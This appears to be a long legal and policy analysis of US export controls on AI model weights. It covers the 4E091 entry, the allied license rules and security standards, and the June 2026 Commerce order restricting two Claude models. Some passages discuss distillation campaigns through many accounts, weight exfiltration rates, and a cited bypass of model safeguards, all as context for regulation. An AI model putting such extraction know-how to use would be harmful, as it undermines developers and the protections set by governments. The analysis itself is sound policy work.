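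BIS justified Note 2 separately, arguing that anyone planning to misuse AI could download the most powerful open-weight model and would have "no incentive" to divert a weaker closed one. Licensing the weaker model would burden its developer without protecting anyone.

The promise of continued monitoring originated in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report published on July 30, 2024 by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Commerce Department. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited the report when it wrote that the government would continue to monitor the risks of open-weight models and assess how to respond if those risks grew. But 4E091 contained no trigger for such a review, and BIS named no capability or number of operations at which the exemption would end. A more capable open-weight model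 would have loosened the control by raising F.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The gap between open-weight and closed models was already small on some measures when BIS wrote the rule. The research firm SemiAnalysis combined four benchmarks into one score, scaled so that the best result in each period is 100. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, scored 94.1, against 95.5 for OpenAI's closed GPT-4o. Among earlier models, the open-weight Llama 2 had scored 39.9, against 75.7 for the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo.

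Since then the gap has mostly been a few months. On its combined capability index, Epoch AI first estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by three months, or about 7 points. For the period from January 2026 it found a gap of four months and 8 points, which it compares to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls this a slight widening since October 2025. The figures give little evidence that open-weight models were steadily catching up over those months, though they didn't fall far behind either.

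Moonshot then released two unusually strong models. In July 2026 it announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4. It was by far the largest open-weight model at the time (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot selected, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. *Kimi K3*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter, predicted that it would bring open models closer to the frontier than at any time since DeepSeek-R1. Kimi K3.1 Pro came closer still. Willison reported that it scored 55 points at launch in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53.

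The gap is wider on some tasks that worry governments. The UK's AI Security Institute found the best open-weight models four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at six to seven months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model. Moonshot has since published K3.1 Pro's weights, so that figure may already be too high. Epoch also found a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

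This unevenness is a problem for Note 2. A closed model can score below K3.1 Pro on an aggregate of benchmarks and still be better at breaking into networks. Note 2 could have exempted such a model even though, contrary to BIS's argument, an attacker would have a reason to steal it.

### What Note 2 would have exempted in late 2026

If 4E091 had been in force, exporters would have needed a value for F, and the evidence supports very different values. By the formula 6 × N × D, a model of Kimi K3's size trained on 40 trillion tokens would reach 10^26 only if it used at least 417 billion weights, or about 15 percent of the total, on each token. Many large models use a smaller share. K3 may therefore be below 10^26, and so may K3.1 Pro.

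Comparing K3.1 Pro with closed models gives a much higher value for F. If the largest training runs had kept growing 4.6-fold a year, they would have used between 3 × 10^27 and 4.5 × 10^27 operations four to seven months before December 2026. F would be in that range if an open-weight model needed as many operations as the closed models of that time to reach the same capability.

The lower estimate is more plausible. *Interconnects* points out that Moonshot competes with Anthropic and OpenAI using "far, far fewer resources". If Moonshot's methods are public, F should not be much higher than its own count. However, Technical Note 3 could raise the number by adding the training of a closed model that wrote enough of the open-weight model's training text.

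The estimate matters a great deal for two closed models from 2025, Claude Opus 4 (about 1.5 × 10^26 operations) and Grok-3 (about 4.6 × 10^26).

| F | Claude Opus 4 | Grok-3 | Limit on added training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^25 | Covered | Covered | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 × 10^26 | Exempt | Covered | 7.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 × 10^27 | Exempt | Exempt | 7.5 × 10^26 |

With the lowest value, an American company would have needed a license to send Grok-3 abroad, even though anyone could download the much newer K3.1 Pro. Note 2 was supposed to prevent such pointless controls. By contrast, the exemption described in the introduction would have covered every closed model below K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's index, including GPT-6 Astra, if BIS had used that index to compare capability. In either case, a Chinese company's release could have changed which American models needed a US license, because Note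 2 counted published models from any country.

BIS's other reasons for the exemption also date from when open-weight models were weaker. Open-weight models now rival closed models newer than the first ones trained with 10^26 operations, the scale at which BIS expected serious danger. If BIS was right, models that anyone can download now pose that danger, however many operations were used to train them. The benefits that BIS listed have presumably grown too, since researchers and small companies have better models to work with. BIS never quantified the dangers or the benefits, so the evidence doesn't establish that the dangers now outweigh the benefits, but it does show that BIS could no longer defend the exemption by pointing to weak open-weight models.

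### Publishing to escape the control

The exemption treated publishing a model's weights more leniently than sharing them with a single recipient. The developer of a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations might have needed a license to send one copy of the weights to a well-guarded data center abroad, but could have published them without a license, making them available to everyone, including the foreign military and intelligence services that BIS wanted to keep them from.

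Commenters on the draft of the 2016 rule raised a version of this objection years before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put weights on the control list. One called internet posting a "loophole" because the site might be obscure and the definition set no minimum posting time. Another warned of "the risk of intentional abuse". BIS answered only that published technology and software are not subject to the EAR.

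A two-terabyte file of weights takes about 44 hours to download at 100 megabits per second. If a developer posted one on an obscure site for a day, nobody at that speed could get a complete copy, but the developer might still claim to have published it. BIS would probably dispute this because the public would not really have had access, but the definition doesn't address the case.

A developer that avoids a license by genuinely publishing its weights gives its competitors the product of months of training and can no longer charge for exclusive access. Publication is more tempting for a company that makes its money elsewhere, for example by selling chips or cloud services, or for one that was already undecided about releasing the weights.

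The usual reply to the objection is that controlling a public file achieves nothing. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that export controls cannot restrict access to the information in patents because anyone can get it from the public record and pass it on. The same is true of published weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that developers cannot recall an open-weight model after release. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) likewise holds that developers lose control on publication, and that export controls work only at the right chokepoints.

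The EAR exempt both the public file and the transaction that makes it public. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, which justifies the exemption for the file but not the one for the transaction. Until the first upload, the developer still has the only copies, and a license requirement could stop the release. If anything, the first upload matters more because it cannot be undone.

A defense of allowing the first upload without a license has to rest on the burdens a license requirement would impose and how much harm it would prevent. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, "destroying the core of open access", and would stifle American innovation without doing much about foreign risks. Requiring permission to publish would also run into free speech law. The argument about foreign risks has become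 stronger since Moonshot's releases, because if an American developer had to withhold its weights, a user abroad could download Kimi K3.1 Pro instead. The argument would be weaker for an American model well ahead of every published one, since users would have no comparable model to download until open-weight developers caught up.

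## License rules, allied exceptions and reach over foreign models

A developer that kept its weights private had to work out who could hold a copy and where. Suppose the San Francisco company from the earlier example has a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and none of the exemptions in the notes to 4E091 applies. The company wants to put copies on its own servers in Toronto, Warsaw and Shanghai, and a Polish firm has asked to buy a copy.

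### A license for every destination

All four transfers needed either a license or a license exception. Section 742.6(a)(13) of the EAR required a license to send 4E091 weights to any destination, including Canada. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited its experience with chips, which Chinese companies had reportedly bought through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. BIS thought weights were at greater risk because a thief can send copies anywhere instantly.

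How BIS would have decided an application is less clear, because its introduction to the rule describes two conflicting policies. In one passage, BIS said it would apply a presumption of denial to "every license application" for these weights. On the next page, it said it would presume denial only for destinations outside a list of allies, and presume approval for those on the list. Besides the United States, the list has 18 members: the United Kingdom, Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Ireland, Spain, Italy, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand.

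The regulation itself differs from both passages. Under section 742.6(b)(14), BIS would presume denial, whatever the destination, if the end user or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters outside the listed countries. BIS did not write a presumption of approval for anyone else, although it included one in the paragraph on chips. An applicant from a listed country could therefore expect approval on the basis of the introduction, but had no rule to cite for it.

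Whether the presumption depends on headquarters or destination matters for companies that operate abroad. If a Chinese company had wanted the weights for its Frankfurt office, BIS would have presumed approval under the introduction, because Germany is on the list, but denial under the regulation. If the San Francisco company had wanted them for its own servers in Shanghai, BIS would have presumed denial under the introduction, but the regulation set no presumption. BIS surely wanted to refuse the Chinese company. The missing presumption for Shanghai looks like an oversight, though BIS could still have denied the application.

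### Storing weights under License Exception AIA

Most companies from listed countries would not have needed to apply for a license, because they could have used License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), the only exception available for 4E091. It covered a transfer of weights if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in a listed country, the recipient was outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and the weights went into a facility that met certain security conditions. A client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, also describes the exception as depending on the recipient's headquarters.

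| Transfer by the San Francisco company | Result |
|---|---|
| To its own servers in Toronto | No license, if the facility was secure enough |
| To its own servers in Warsaw | No license, if the facility was secure enough |
| To a Polish firm in Warsaw | License needed, presumption of denial |
| To the same Polish firm's branch in Toronto | License needed, presumption of denial |
| To its own servers in Shanghai | License needed, no presumption in the regulation |

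An American company could thus keep its weights in Poland, but a Polish company could not normally obtain those weights anywhere. Only 10 of the 27 European Union members were on the list of allies, and Poland was not one of them. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a law firm's summary, calls the listed allies "Tier 1", the arms-embargoed countries "Tier 3" and everyone else "Tier 2". BIS did not use these names in the regulation, but they became the usual shorthand.

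### What a secure facility had to do

The security conditions came from paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of supplement no. 10 to part 748, a set of guidelines that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote mainly for data centers seeking approval to receive large numbers of chips. BIS gave facilities until January 15, 2026, to comply with these three paragraphs, eight months after most of the rule's other deadlines.

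Paragraph 14 set the baseline requirements. The facility had to meet FedRAMP High, the security standards that the US government applies to cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Model weights had to receive the highest rating for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The core server areas could have no windows, and the site needed either a 24-hour guard patrol or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.

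Paragraph 15 dealt with attacks specific to AI. Operators had to store the weights on dedicated devices that no other organization used, log how people used the model and follow the National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI systems. They also had to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights and limit its output to the rate needed for its legitimate purpose. If that rate was high enough to extract the weights within six months, the interface could offer access only through a narrow API secured against extraction.

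Copying a two-terabyte file off a server over six months takes about 127 kilobytes per second. A chatbot that writes 100 tokens per second for each user, at roughly four bytes per token, reaches that rate with about 320 simultaneous users. Almost any commercial service would therefore have needed the narrow API. Such a cap slows down a thief who uses the same interface as customers, which gives the operator time to notice, but it doesn't make theft impossible.

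Paragraph 18 required the operator to vet everyone with access and run a program to detect insiders who might leak the weights. BIS advised against giving unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Former employees of private companies from those places needed additional vetting.

### Models trained abroad on controlled chips

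BIS also claimed authority over weights that had never been in the United States. It used a foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to foreign items made with specified US technology or equipment. Under section 734.9(l), foreign-made weights above the threshold were subject to the EAR if the developer had produced them with advanced chips or servers that were themselves subject to the EAR. Foreign direct product rules were written for factories, so BIS treated the data center as a "plant" and its chips as "major components."

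Suppose a developer in Abu Dhabi trains a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations on chips made in Taiwan. The chips are subject to the EAR because their manufacturer used US technology, and the weights are subject to the EAR because the developer used the chips. The developer doesn't need a license to keep the weights on the machines where it trained them, because that involves no transfer. Sending a copy to its own data center in Cairo is a reexport and needs a US license. BIS would presume denial because the developer's headquarters are outside the listed countries. Selling a copy to another firm in Abu Dhabi would also need a license and face the same presumption, even though no American company, citizen or server takes part in either transfer.

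A developer in Paris that trained a similar model would have faced fewer restrictions. It could have used License Exception AIA to send a copy to a German bank if the bank's facility met the American security conditions. It would have needed a license to sell a copy to a Polish bank, and BIS would have applied a presumption of denial even though France and Poland are both in the European Union.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified this reach by its finding that many foreign developers used, or planned to use, chips made directly with US technology, and by its view that weights are equally dangerous wherever they are trained. The rule did not cover developers who trained only on chips outside US jurisdiction or who published their weights. BIS also seems to have made a drafting error. For the review of license applications, section 734.9(l) refers to the paragraph on chips,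 which contains a presumption of approval for listed allies, but BIS says in the introduction that the policy for foreign-made weights was the same as for American ones.

### Employees and cloud customers

The waiver for deemed exports to employees was narrower in the regulation than in BIS's introduction. The introduction referred to anyone who worked for a company headquartered in a listed country, but the regulation covered only "permanent regular employees". A visiting researcher on the payroll of a Polish university would probably still have needed a license.

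The waiver did not depend on nationality, so a Chinese citizen on the permanent staff could have worked with the weights in San Francisco. It also did not require the checks on past employment that applied to staff at a storage site abroad. But if the same employee had copied the weights to a laptop and taken it to Beijing, the company would have needed a license for an ordinary export.

A foreign company can also use a cloud provider to train a model inside the United States. Suppose the Californian subsidiary of a Singaporean company rents a cluster in Oregon, trains a covered model and receives the finished weights. Giving the weights to the subsidiary is not an export, but the subsidiary could then send them to Singapore. BIS added this situation to its list of red flags, or warning signs for exporters. The provider had to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If the customer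 did, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. A provider that ignored the red flag risked liability for aiding a violation.

BIS was stricter about chips abroad than about chips in the United States. Companies that received chips under License Exception AIA had to certify that they would not rent them out to train covered models for customers from outside the listed countries. A provider inside the United States could rent out chips for this training, as long as the weights stayed in the country or the exporter got a license.

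### Why use through an API stayed free

A bank in Warsaw or a university in Cairo could use the San Francisco company's model over an API without a license under 4E091. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed no new restrictions on APIs or on applications built on a model. Its guidelines for approved data centers also let those centers offer APIs and rent out chips for running models. BIS wrote that it would prohibit these activities only if it imposed equivalent restrictions on computing resources in the United States.

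Restricting possession of model weights while permitting use of the models fits how developers sell closed models. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, leading American developers typically host their models in the United States, so foreign customers can use them without the weights leaving the country. BIS could therefore restrict exports of the weights without closing the main export market.

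BIS was mostly worried about irreversible losses, and a developer can cut off an API customer. It also hoped that a staged release would give governments time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights spread.

The argument is weaker if remote use is itself dangerous. An API customer who gets past the safeguards can do harm without having the weights, and a foreign developer can use the model's answers to train a competing model. Technical Note 3 could bring such a model under 4E091, but its developer would already have the capability. BIS was relying on companies to supervise their customers well enough, which the Commerce Department was no longer willing to do when it restricted access to two Claude models in June 2026.

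### Where the control could fail

A license requirement does not stop thieves, because they do not apply for licenses. The scheme's security conditions could have made theft harder, but they applied only to weights stored abroad and to data centers that wanted special approval to receive chips. A developer that stored its weights in Toronto needed a guarded building with no windows in its core server areas, but it could set its own standard for its own servers in San Francisco. The Bureau of Industry and Security believed that developers already held their most advanced closed weights closely. They have a commercial reason to do so, but that may not be enough to protect the weights from a foreign intelligence service.

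BIS would also have struggled to monitor exporters, honest or not. At 10 gigabits per second, a two-terabyte file can be sent abroad in 27 minutes without going through customs. For chips sent under License Exception AIA, BIS required a certificate from the recipient, which the exporter had to submit to BIS for large orders. For weights, the exporter only had to keep records, so BIS might have learned of a transfer during an audit years later, or not at all.

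Even with the file in hand, an investigator could not easily tell whether 4E091 covered it. The test was the number of training operations, which depends on the number of weights and the number of training tokens, and the file shows only the number of weights. BIS would have needed the developer's training logs. It could have demanded them from an American company that had classified its own model as exempt, but a developer in Abu Dhabi might have refused. BIS had some leverage over such a developer because it could deny its next shipment of chips, but only as long as the developer had no other supplier.

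The foreign direct product rule depended on allies accepting American jurisdiction over their own companies' work. The Paris developer had to follow US security standards to share a French model with a German customer, and had to treat a Polish customer as a likely diversion risk. A government might have tolerated this while very few models were above the threshold. As more European developers reached it, their governments would have had more reason to object, or to encourage companies to buy chips outside US control.

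### What companies, governments and analysts said

The public argument in early 2025 was mostly about chips. Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit Burdensome AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) lists Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Senate Republicans and European Union officials as critics of the rule as a whole. Seven Republican senators asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick in April to withdraw it. According to Jenner & Block, they argued that it burdened US companies and would drive other countries toward "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes. This argument is stronger for chips, which BIS rationed by country, than for closed weights, since foreign customers could still use American models remotely. It is therefore harder to document European resentment of the weight control in particular than to predict it from the rule's design.

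Anthropic develops closed models and so would have had to comply with the rule. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) strongly supported the rule and asked the government to keep it in force while making any changes. Almost all of the comment concerns chips, smuggling and competition with China. On weights, Anthropic asked only for "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights" and did not propose a threshold or discuss the one in 4E091.

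The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gave weights more prominence. Its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework* made protecting key models stored abroad one of three goals for a successor to the rule. It described weight theft as a potential "compute shortcut" for adversaries, because a country that steals a trained model avoids the training run that chip controls are supposed to prevent. This is probably the best argument for combining chip and weight controls. However, it supports the security conditions more directly than it supports the license requirement, and it applies just as much to weights stored in the United States.

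The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, addressed export policy more generally in its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The points it raised for future rules included algorithmic progress and the focus on pre-training over other AI workloads. Both points bear on 4E091, which had a fixed threshold and ignored computing power used after training.

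A comment published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, disagreed with Anthropic and IAPS. It treated the worldwide spread of American models as a resource, because developers need usage data from around the world for their research. Unrestricted API access answers much of this concern, since a developer can collect such data from a model hosted in San Francisco, but it does not help with foreign customers who insist on running a model on their own machines. Under 4E091, an American company could not have sold the weights of its best closed model to such a customer in Poland or India without a license that BIS expected to deny. A Chinese company with a competing open-weight model could have supplied that customer immediately.

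## The entry's withdrawal and the June 2026 order on two Claude models

On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department said in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind and replace it, as critics had wanted. Entry 4E091 nevertheless stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official compilation of US agency rules, for another eighteen months. In June 2026, while the entry was still there, Commerce restricted two of Anthropic's models by letter, including their remote use, which 4E091 had not restricted.

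### Eighteen months on the books

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, according to the law firm Akin Gump's alert *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Commerce released three guidance documents on chips at the same time but offered no replacement for the control on weights.

A year later, on May 12, 2026, GAO answered Senator Warren's question about whether the press release was itself a rule. GAO's general counsel concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that part of it was. This matters because, under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must send a new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rule can take effect, and Congress then has 60 days to disapprove it through special procedures. Commerce had not treated its press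 release as a rule.

The decision treats the planned rescission and the refusal to enforce separately. One version of the press release said that Commerce had "announced" the rescission and another that Commerce had "initiated" it, but the department told GAO that it had only begun the process. Congress therefore had nothing final to review. The refusal to enforce, however, was a final decision that applied to every exporter from the day of the announcement, so it was a rule and Commerce should have submitted it to Congress.

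Commerce had argued that the announcement was not final under a test that the federal appeals court in Washington uses. GAO replied that the test determines when a private party can sue, not when Congress can review a rule. Commerce also argued that it had only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion, and compared the announcement to a Justice Department memorandum on prosecuting people who enter the country illegally. That memorandum reassigned prosecutors without changing the law for anyone. Commerce's decision is hard to describe as an internal matter, because its purpose was to relieve companies of a legal duty. Commerce had stopped applying a licensing requirement altogether, and had itself told GAO that this would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties."

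GAO's decision did not require BIS to enforce the regulation, but it left exporters with some legal risk. The regulation still required a license to export a covered model's weights. If the San Francisco company had sold such weights to the Polish firm in late 2025 without one, it would have been relying on an announcement that, in GAO's view, could not take effect until Congress had received it. Pillsbury concluded that companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. The risk was probably small, since the department plainly did not want to bring such a case.

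BIS had meanwhile tried and failed to replace the rule. In the spring 2025 regulatory agenda, quoted by Chemical Facility Security News, BIS said it intended to rescind "portions" of the rule's changes, which left open whether 4E091 would be removed. BIS sent a draft final rule to the White House in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. An official then told Reuters that the proposal had never got beyond an early draft, according to 3DTested's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. The controversy was about hardware, particularly a plan to make foreign companies invest in exchange for exports.

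The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the entry, 4E091, on November 19, 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) mainly restricts the supply of computing power to Chinese companies through data centers abroad, but its last item "formally rescinds" the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept two other parts of the 2025 rule, a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips, neither of which controls weights. The separate foreign direct product rule for weights applied only to items described in 4E091, so it now covers nothing. The new rule is interim, and the public can comment on it until January 19, 2027.

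Closed weights therefore have the same status as before January 2025. To the extent that they are technology under the EAR, they belong to the residual class EAR99, and an exporter needs a license only if a catch-all control applies. Commerce had used one of these controls against Anthropic five months before the November rule, and BIS did not list any change to it in the rule's summary.

### The letters to Anthropic

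Commerce acted through an is-informed letter, a notice in which BIS tells one company that it needs a license for a stated item or transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. A letter might stop a chip company from shipping to a certain factory in Shanghai without affecting its other business. The government keeps the letters private and often follows them with public restrictions.

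The June 12, 2026 letter was much broader. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain an individual license before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, including deemed exports. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's report on the text, carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Officials cited a way around the model's safeguards. The requirement covered foreign persons everywhere, including a Canadian lawyer in Toronto and a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco. It did not apply to U.S. permanent residents, whom the EAR treat like citizens.

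Anthropic launched the models on June 9, three days before the letter, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*. The company had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not mention.

Lutnick gave two legal bases, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyzes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a license for any item subject to the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk that it will serve a military-intelligence end use or end user in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of ECRA, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security.

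The first basis fits the order awkwardly, because section 744.22 concerns particular countries and Lutnick restricted the nationals of every country. He could have defended this as BIS defended the worldwide scope of 4E091, by arguing that adversaries buy through third countries. A Russian intelligence officer, for example, can open an account from anywhere. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive capabilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on this ground. The diversion argument is also much weaker for people whose identity Anthropic knew, such as its own engineers, than for anonymous customers.

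The second basis raises a procedural question. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817(b)(2)(B) before treating the models as an emerging technology. They also asked about the evidence for a military-intelligence risk and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). If other models did, a foreign military could have used those instead.

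Lutnick did not cite 4E091. The entry was still in force, but Commerce chose not to apply it. Some commentary is wrong about the entry's status. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, wrote that President Trump had rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule immediately on retaking office. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, dates the rescission to May 2025 and gives it as a reason why Commerce was unlikely to classify the models under a list entry.

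The entry would have been of little use to Lutnick anyway, since it did not restrict API access and exempted most foreign employees of American developers. To stop Anthropic from serving customers in Warsaw and Cairo, Commerce had to treat use of the model as an export.

Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On June 26 he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to the organizations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the approved organizations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. In the letter, Lutnick credited Anthropic with committing to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but did not say what these would be. He left the restrictions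 on Fable 5 in place. Miller reported that on June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a BIS evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by them. Fable 5 had been unavailable for 18 days.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

If a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 about a contract, the question and the answer cross the border, but the weights stay on the server. Commerce's order assumed that this exchange was an export of the model. Mayer Brown points out that the same reasoning could extend to other cloud products that foreigners use, especially security tools that find software vulnerabilities.

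The June 12 letter took its terms from the EAR. For people abroad, it covered "sending or taking" the model out of the United States. For foreign persons inside the country, it covered a "release" of the model, the term used in the deemed export rule. The Harvard Law Review essay compares "release" with BIS's 2016 explanation, which says a release has to reveal the technology. "Merely seeing an item briefly" does not necessarily do so, and neither does "theoretical or potential access" to it. A Fable 5 user sees no weights, architecture or source code, so the essay considers it "a considerable stretch" to call an answer a release of the model. "Sending or taking" looks no easier for Commerce to show, since a person in Toronto can use the model without anyone sending or taking it there.

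It is also unclear what the controlled item was. BIS had treated weights as technology in 4E091, but Mayer Brown believes the letter was the first time Commerce had treated a whole AI model that way. The EAR's definition of technology does mention "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, so its drafters almost certainly did not have chatbots in mind.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks weights fit export control law most clearly because they are the technology itself. A control on weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees and almost none of its customers. The order's restriction on employees who could open the weight files therefore had the firmest legal footing. It may also have been the most counterproductive part of the order, since Anthropic might have needed some of those employees to repair the safeguards.

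#### Earlier guidance on cloud services

BIS had long before answered a similar question for ordinary software, concluding in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network is a service outside the EAR. It reaffirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, summarizes BIS's position that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it remotely on an American server, provided that they cannot download it and do not receive any code, license key or controlled technology. An AI model behind an API seems to meet all these conditions. Mayer Brown counts three such opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and notes that they were still on the BIS website after the letter to Anthropic.

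BIS can revise its advisory opinions, so the more important question is whether ECRA permits the change. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this authority. The bill is weak evidence of that, because one chamber's vote in 2026 cannot establish what Congress meant when it passed ECRA in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has.

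BIS's November 2026 rule is more informative. To stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad, BIS required a license for the chips themselves when the exporter knows that a data center will supply large amounts of computing power to such companies. A data center that starts doing so later also needs a license. BIS thus restricted hardware that had crossed a border, rather than simply declaring that renting a chip remotely is an export. That approach would not reach a model on a server in Oregon, because neither the weights nor the server has to leave the country. Morrison Foerster warns, however, that the rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier remote access arrangements, so BIS may be moving away from its old view.

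#### Object code and distillation

Commerce could argue that giving customers access to a model indirectly releases its technology over time, because with enough of the model's answers they could train another model to reproduce its capabilities. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of using this method, called distillation, to extract capabilities from Claude.

The Harvard Law Review essay responds with an analogy to object code, which the deemed export rule does not cover even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct part of the source code from it. The essay argues that, by the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answer a release of the model.

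The analogy is helpful but limited. The object code exclusion applies only inside the United States, so a company that sends controlled object code to Toronto has exported it. Commerce could also argue that the drafters wrote the exclusion because object code would otherwise have counted, and that no written exclusion exists for access to models. For customers abroad, the old opinions on hosted software are a closer precedent because they deal with programs that stay where they are.

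The distillation argument is weaker for a single user than for someone who controls many accounts. In the earlier example of a student model, the teacher wrote 10 trillion tokens. One user continuously receiving 100 tokens per second would need about 3,200 years to collect that much text, while someone with 10,000 such accounts could do it in about four months. Copying a single skill takes far less text, so these figures overstate the difficulty for a determined competitor. They still suggest that distillation is a reason to look for coordinated accounts and limit their output, but a poor reason to cut off a lawyer with one subscription. A distilled model also has its own weights, so even a successful campaign copies what the teacher can do without taking the teacher's weights.

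#### Answers as technology

Rozenshtein offers Commerce a more promising argument, based on a model's individual answers. The EAR define technology as information necessary for, among other things, the development or use of controlled items, which can include equipment and software for cyberattacks. If a model tells a foreign user how to build such a tool, the answer may itself be controlled technology, and the developer has clearly released it to that user. The old opinions on hosted software would not protect the developer, because they are based on the assumption that the user receives no controlled technology.

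This works for some answers but fails for most. A translated menu, for example, is not technology for anything on the control list. Rozenshtein recognizes that to justify blocking every foreign user, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about whether they could. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that Lutnick's letter named two models but no category of answers, and did not identify the controlled items that the answers would help to make. Answers that the model has not yet written also look like the "potential access" that BIS had said was not a release. A narrower order, such as one requiring a license for working attack code against unpatched software, would have been easier to justify legally. Anthropic could then have kept the models running for everything else, if its filters were good enough.

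The essay also suggests that Anthropic could rely on the exemption for published software because the models were widely available. That argument seems weak, since the exemption requires that the public can obtain the item and pass it on, and no customer could obtain the weights.

Treasury might have had a better claim to regulate access. Its sanctions on Russia already apply to some cloud services, under a different statute that covers many kinds of transactions. But that statute protects "informational materials", and Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

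### The government's defense and the lawsuit

Kessler defended the order at a hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he called it the result of "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another office in the Commerce Department, and said that the government assesses frontier models independently.

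He also said that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review license applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter. His answer is reasonable under section 744.22, but it does not settle the House members' question about section 4817. Lutnick had invoked that provision as well, and the members were asking about a process written into the statute.

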